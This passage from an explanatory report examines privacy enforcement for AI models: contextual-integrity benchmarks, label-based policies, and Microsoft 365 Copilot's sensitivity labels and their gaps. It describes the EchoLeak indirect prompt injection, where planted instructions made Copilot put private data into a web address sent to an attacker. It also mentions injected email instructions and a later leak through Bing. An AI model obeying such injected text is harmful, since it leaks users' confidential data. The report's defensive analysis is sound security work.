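| Claim | Works that follow it (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 |
| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 |
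| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 |
| Norms need an assessment of their ethical legitimacy | 0 |

They say that many of the works measure something simpler, such as whether a model leaks "sensitive" data or shares more than a task requires. AirGapAgent, for instance, treats data as private if the task doesn't need them. Under that rule, an assistant summarizing Oil Company-A's file would have no reason to send the illness report to the health authority, although the norms require it.

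The works also use substitutes for norms. Some use statutes, but a lawful act can still violate privacy, as when someone photographs a stranger on a train. Others use surveys, but preferences can conflict with justified norms. Patients may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, even though it serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point, followed by the kind of ethical assessment Nissenbaum describes.

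They also criticise how these works measured models' judgements about flows, which can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the options. Several of the works averaged repeated answers to the same prompt, but none tested for the effects of wording or order. A model that tends to pick the first option might approve improper flows because "appropriate" came first. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend asking each question in several ways and accepting an answer only if most versions of the question produce it.

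Nissenbaum's own account partly justifies the criticised works. She says that a reader may accept her first claim, or the first two, without the rest. She also allows designers to fix some parameters in a narrow setting, such as an access-control system for a single hospital. Three of the nine works deliberately left the legitimacy of norms out of scope. The problem is also not limited to AI. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) find that quantitative studies of people and computers also rarely use the full framework to evaluate flows. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that the earlier work is not obsolete, and that researchers may borrow parts of the theory if they are careful about what they claim.

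The criticism is stronger against claims that a benchmark score measures privacy than against building software around approximate norms. When the assistant is about to send an email, it needs an existing rule because it cannot convene lawyers, ethicists and the people affected. Those people can settle the rule beforehand, but researchers don't yet have a complete method for doing so. A project by Michael Tschantz and Nissenbaum, described in CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023), made progress on enforcing norms that restrict flows and on deriving norms from a context's purpose, but found that more work was needed on how contexts form and who determines their purposes.

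### Letting norms choose the policy and code enforce it

The best argument for labels is that comparing two sets gives the same result however the request is presented. Ben can invent an emergency or hide an instruction in an email, and the assistant still cannot send him Oil Company-A's file. If a model judges whether each flow is appropriate, it has to judge correctly despite every such trick, and it may judge the same request differently on another day.

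The case for norms is that a proof about labels cannot show whether the policy is bad. The firm could verify every line of its label tracker and still give Ben the treatment dates, because the policy allows it. It could also pass every check and fail to report a chemical hazard. Stricter labels would keep the dates from Ben, but they would also prevent the scheduling the director supplied the dates for, and they would not get the hazard reported.

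These arguments concern different tasks, so a system can use norms to write the policy and conventional code to apply it. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) describes such a system, designed before language-model agents existed. It collects people's expectations about flows and translates them into rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. Software then checks whether each flow complies. The technical report describes a survey with more than 450 participants and 1,400 questions. Persuasion cannot change how the software applies a rule. But the rules come from a survey, so Shvartzshnaider's later warning about treating preferences as norms also applies to this design.

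Datta and colleagues' algorithm, reduce, handles facts that software cannot determine. It takes a policy and a log in which each fact is true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as the log allows, and returns the remaining conditions. They designed it mainly for audits after the event, but it can also run before an action. Suppose the firm lets a person receive the treatment dates only if he works on Bank-A's account and the purpose is scheduling.

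| What the log shows | Result | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Ben does not work on Bank-A's account | False | Refuses |
| Ben works on the account; purpose unknown | "The purpose is scheduling" | Asks a person to decide |
| Ben works on the account; a person has confirmed the purpose | True | Sends the dates |

The algorithm always finishes, and the conditions it returns are equivalent to the original policy no matter what is later added to the log. In tests on simulated logs, it handled the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule. A second algorithm recommends how often human auditors should inspect the conditions that only they can judge.

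The logic requires the sender to tag each message with the people and types of information it contains, but a language-model assistant writes prose without such tags. If another model adds them, it can miss a paraphrase, as FlowSeal's comparing model can. Taint tracking could instead tag each answer with everything in the assistant's context. Some of these tags would be unnecessary, so people would have to answer more questions, but the rule would not miss a disclosure because a model failed to detect it.

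The firm could also follow AirGapAgent's sequence when determining the purpose. A model would classify Ana's request as scheduling before the assistant read any email or file, and code would then apply the labels for that purpose throughout the session. A stranger's message could not change the classification, and any later change would need a person's approval. This doesn't help if the requester is dishonest. Ben can claim to be scheduling a meeting and receive the dates, but the log will record the purpose he gave, and an auditor can check whether he arranged the meeting.

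## Microsoft 365 Copilot: sensitivity labels in an enterprise assistant

Many offices already label documents and use an assistant that checks the labels. One such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It had 15 million paid seats in early 2026, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a post on Office365ITPros, a site for administrators. The labels it checks come from Purview, Microsoft's collection of data-security tools, and are separate from the FIDES labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

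A sensitivity label is a named mark, such as "Confidential", that an organisation defines and attaches to files and emails. Some labels only add a footer. Others encrypt the item and list who may open it and what they may do with it, so they resemble the sets of permitted readers used so far. Suppose the firm's assistant is Copilot and the firm's labels all use encryption.

### What Copilot may read

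Copilot works with the permissions of the user who prompts it. Microsoft states that neither the user nor the language model ever receives stored data that the user cannot access. In effect, Copilot acts as a separate subject for each user, and each subject obeys Bell–LaPadula's simple security property as long as the file permissions are correct.

For encrypted items, Copilot also checks two usage rights. VIEW lets a person open the item, and EXTRACT lets them copy text from it. Copilot needs both to summarize the item, which makes sense because a summary is a kind of copy. If Ben has only VIEW, Copilot can give him a link to the file but not a summary.

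An administrator can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with a chosen label, even for users who are allowed to read it. Office365ITPros tested such a policy with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The reply revealed that the email existed, which did no harm because the tester had written it. In July 2026, Microsoft announced a standard message for these cases, saying only that a policy restricted some content.

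### How new content gets its label

When someone uses Copilot to create content from a labelled item, the new content inherits that item's label and its protection settings. If there are several sources, Copilot uses the label with the highest priority, a number that administrators assign to each label. The destination may already have a label, and Microsoft explains that an inherited label replaces one with a lower priority, even one that a person chose by hand, but never one with a higher priority. The full rule is therefore

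priority(new label) = max(priority(existing label), priorities of all source labels).

| Product | What Copilot does with the highest-priority label |
|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Displays it on the response |
| Word, PowerPoint and Outlook | Applies it to new content |
| Copilot Cowork, which carries out long tasks across several applications | Displays it on the response and applies it to new Word, PowerPoint and Outlook content |
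| Files that Copilot generates, since 1 July 2026 | Applies it to the file |

The last row comes from Kusenberg (2026), *Copilot Created the Document*, a consultant's account of Microsoft's release notes. Files created by Copilot did not previously inherit labels automatically. Kusenberg tried the new behaviour by asking Copilot to turn a conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report, and the report was labelled "Highly Confidential". The evidence is the label in Word. He points out that Copilot's own sentence about the classification proves nothing, because a model wrote it. One demonstration doesn't establish that every file type behaves the same way.

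The label on a chat response is only displayed to the user and isn't metadata that other software can check. Ana can see from it how sensitive an answer's sources are, but if she retypes a sentence from the answer in an email, the label isn't carried over.

If Copilot can't apply an inherited label to an existing document, for instance because the document is read-only, it doesn't add the text, which is safe by default. If it can't label a file it has generated, it notifies the user and relies on the user to decide the classification before sharing or storing the file. Users can also replace an inherited label at any time, or remove it if the organisation doesn't require labels, so anyone who creates a document with Copilot can downgrade it.

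The rule covers the data "used" for a response, which could mean everything in the model's context or only the files the answer cites. Only the first reading matches the default of joining all the labels in the context.

### Two labels with no order

Taking the highest priority gives the same result as the join when the labels form a single ranking, as military levels do. It fails when neither label is above the other, as with the labels for the two oil companies. Suppose the firm has a compliance officer who may read every file, and its administrator ranks the labels as follows.

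| Label | Priority | Who may read |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-A | 1 | Ana, Ben, the compliance officer |
| Oil Company-A only | 2 | Ana, the compliance officer |
| Oil Company-B only | 3 | Ben, the compliance officer |

The officer asks Copilot to write a document that compares two files.

| Sources | Label that Copilot applies | Readers under that label | Readers under the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-A and Oil Company-A | Oil Company-A only | Ana, the officer | Ana, the officer |
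| Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B | Oil Company-B only | Ben, the officer | The officer |

In the second row, the encryption lets Ben open a document that contains Oil Company-A's secrets. The officer would still have to send it to him or save it in a shared folder, but the label is supposed to protect the secrets even if the officer makes that mistake. Swapping the two priorities would expose Oil Company-B's secrets to Ana instead.

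The underlying problem is that a maximum always returns one of its inputs, whereas the join of two labels may be a third label. Adding a "Compliance only" label at priority 4 would not change the result, because neither source has that label. The priority rule is safe for every combination only if, whenever label *b* has a higher priority than label *a*,

readers(*b*) ⊆ readers(*a*).

Microsoft's guidance for agent developers has the same gap. Microsoft acknowledges that choosing a label for an agent's output "is not trivial" when its sources have different labels, and its *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* requires the output to inherit the most restrictive of them. But neither oil company's label is more restrictive than the other.

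The officer can avoid the problem by giving the empty document the "Compliance only" label before she asks Copilot to fill it, but she has to remember to do this. An inherited label never replaces one with a higher priority, so neither adviser can open the document.

### Labels that Copilot does not recognise

Inheritance also assumes that Copilot can find a label on each source. Microsoft lists several cases in which it can't:

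- A label on a team or a SharePoint site does not pass to the items inside. If Copilot summarizes channel messages from a team labelled "Confidential", the summary shows no such label.
- Copilot does not recognise labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.
- A label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date, time or recipients. A question about Monday's meetings can therefore return unlabelled data.
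- Copilot Chat ignores labels on data that it reaches through connectors to outside systems.
- Copilot can use the firm's own labels but not another organisation's, so a label that Oil Company-A's staff put on a file has no effect on the firm's assistant.

In all these cases a label is unavailable to the assistant, so the rule for combining labels produces the wrong label even though the rule is correct. For example, if Copilot combines unlabelled chat messages with a file labelled "General", the new document can inherit "General" however sensitive the messages were.

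Microsoft has closed some of these gaps. Its *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026) announced label inheritance for meeting transcripts, recordings and notes, generally available from June, but administrators have to turn it on. Another control would keep unlabeled sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release date. The control would apply only to items that Purview has already classified as sensitive, so it would depend on how well that classification works.

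### Information barriers and shared channels

Microsoft 365 also has information barriers, which administrators use to stop chosen groups of staff from communicating or sharing files with each other. They resemble a Chinese Wall, except that the restrictions depend on groups the administrator sets in advance rather than on what each person has already read.

Microsoft's list of Purview controls that work on Copilot includes sensitivity labels, encryption and DLP but not information barriers. A barrier may still affect Copilot indirectly, because Copilot can't use a file that the barrier prevents Ben from opening. This is weaker protection than checking what Copilot writes and who receives it.

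Channel Agent, a related product, answers questions inside a Teams channel, where several people can read the reply. It does not support information barriers, and Microsoft warns that it might return information that crosses them. It checks the usage rights of the person who asks, but not those of the other members. If Ana and Ben share a channel and Ana asks about Oil Company-A, Ben can read the answer.

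Ana was allowed to read the file, so the failure is in sending the reply to the channel. The permitted-readers policy in FIDES would check everyone in the channel against the readers on the file's label and block the reply. Channel Agent instead warns the person asking. Administrators can turn the agent off, but they can't use a DLP policy to keep labelled files out of its summaries.

### EchoLeak: data leaving after a permitted read

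On 11 June 2025, Microsoft published an advisory for CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Copilot that Aim Security had found and named EchoLeak. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated it critical. An attacker could make Copilot send out a user's information without the user doing anything.

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes the general pattern as a combination of private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out of the system. The attacker's instructions cause the assistant to fetch private data and put it into a web address, and a request for that address sends the data to the attacker's server. Willison had already seen such attacks in a dozen products, so the weakness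 was not unique to Microsoft.

The information at risk included emails, spreadsheets and chats, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw three days after the advisory and listed exploitation as "none", according to GCVE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). This supports Microsoft's account, although an assessment made so soon could not rule out an unnoticed attack.

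EchoLeak violated the assumption that the system controls data after a permitted read. Copilot was allowed to read the user's files, but the attacker received the data through a web request that should have been treated as a sink. Accurate sensitivity labels would not have been enough to prevent this, because the inheritance rule applies to documents, not web requests. The labels also record only confidentiality, so Copilot's output is not marked as lower-integrity after it reads a stranger's email.

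In June 2026, after the fix, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* that security researchers had found another Copilot flaw, which exposed company files and authentication codes. Despite its headline, the report is not evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

### The labelled emails that Copilot summarized

In early 2026, a fault caused Copilot Chat to summarize confidential emails that some organisations' DLP policies should have kept out of it. No attacker was involved. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

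According to the advisory, a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders do not appear to have been affected. In a statement to Neowin, reported in *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*, Microsoft said the fault affected only emails that the user had written and stored in those two folders in desktop Outlook. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that whole threads, including incoming messages, were probably exposed, but this is an inference from how email threads work. Fox News reports that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected.

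Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, which is plausible because Copilot was showing people their own emails. Its claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because the policy was supposed to keep these emails away from the model and, for two folders, it did not. Once an email is in the model's context, its contents can also influence whatever the user asks Copilot to write next, including a message to somebody else.

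The labels were present and correct in this case, but Copilot did not meet the requirement that every path to the data pass through the check. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, and Bell–LaPadula, FIDES and LLMbda all depend on it. Proving that a check makes the right decision does not protect the data if a search of the Sent Items folder bypasses the check. Office365ITPros remarked that this folder would have been easy to test, and asked whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. The published statements do not settle this.

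Complete mediation is easier to establish for a small agent, where one loop handles every tool call, than for an assistant that reads data through many applications. Several of Microsoft's changes in 2026 extended existing checks to paths they had missed. *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (Microsoft, 2026) announced that label-based policies would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, and Microsoft (2026) listed the change as launched by 17 July. Microsoft (2026) also extended a label setting that had stopped only some Office features from analysing a file's contents, so that it applies to all features that do this in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, including Copilot. Administrators might not know that the setting exists, since Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026)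 notes that they can configure it only through PowerShell.

Microsoft's documentation still describes an exception for its Edge browser. If Ben opens an encrypted document in a tab and has VIEW but not EXTRACT usage rights, Copilot in Edge can use the text unless the firm has also set up DLP for the browser.
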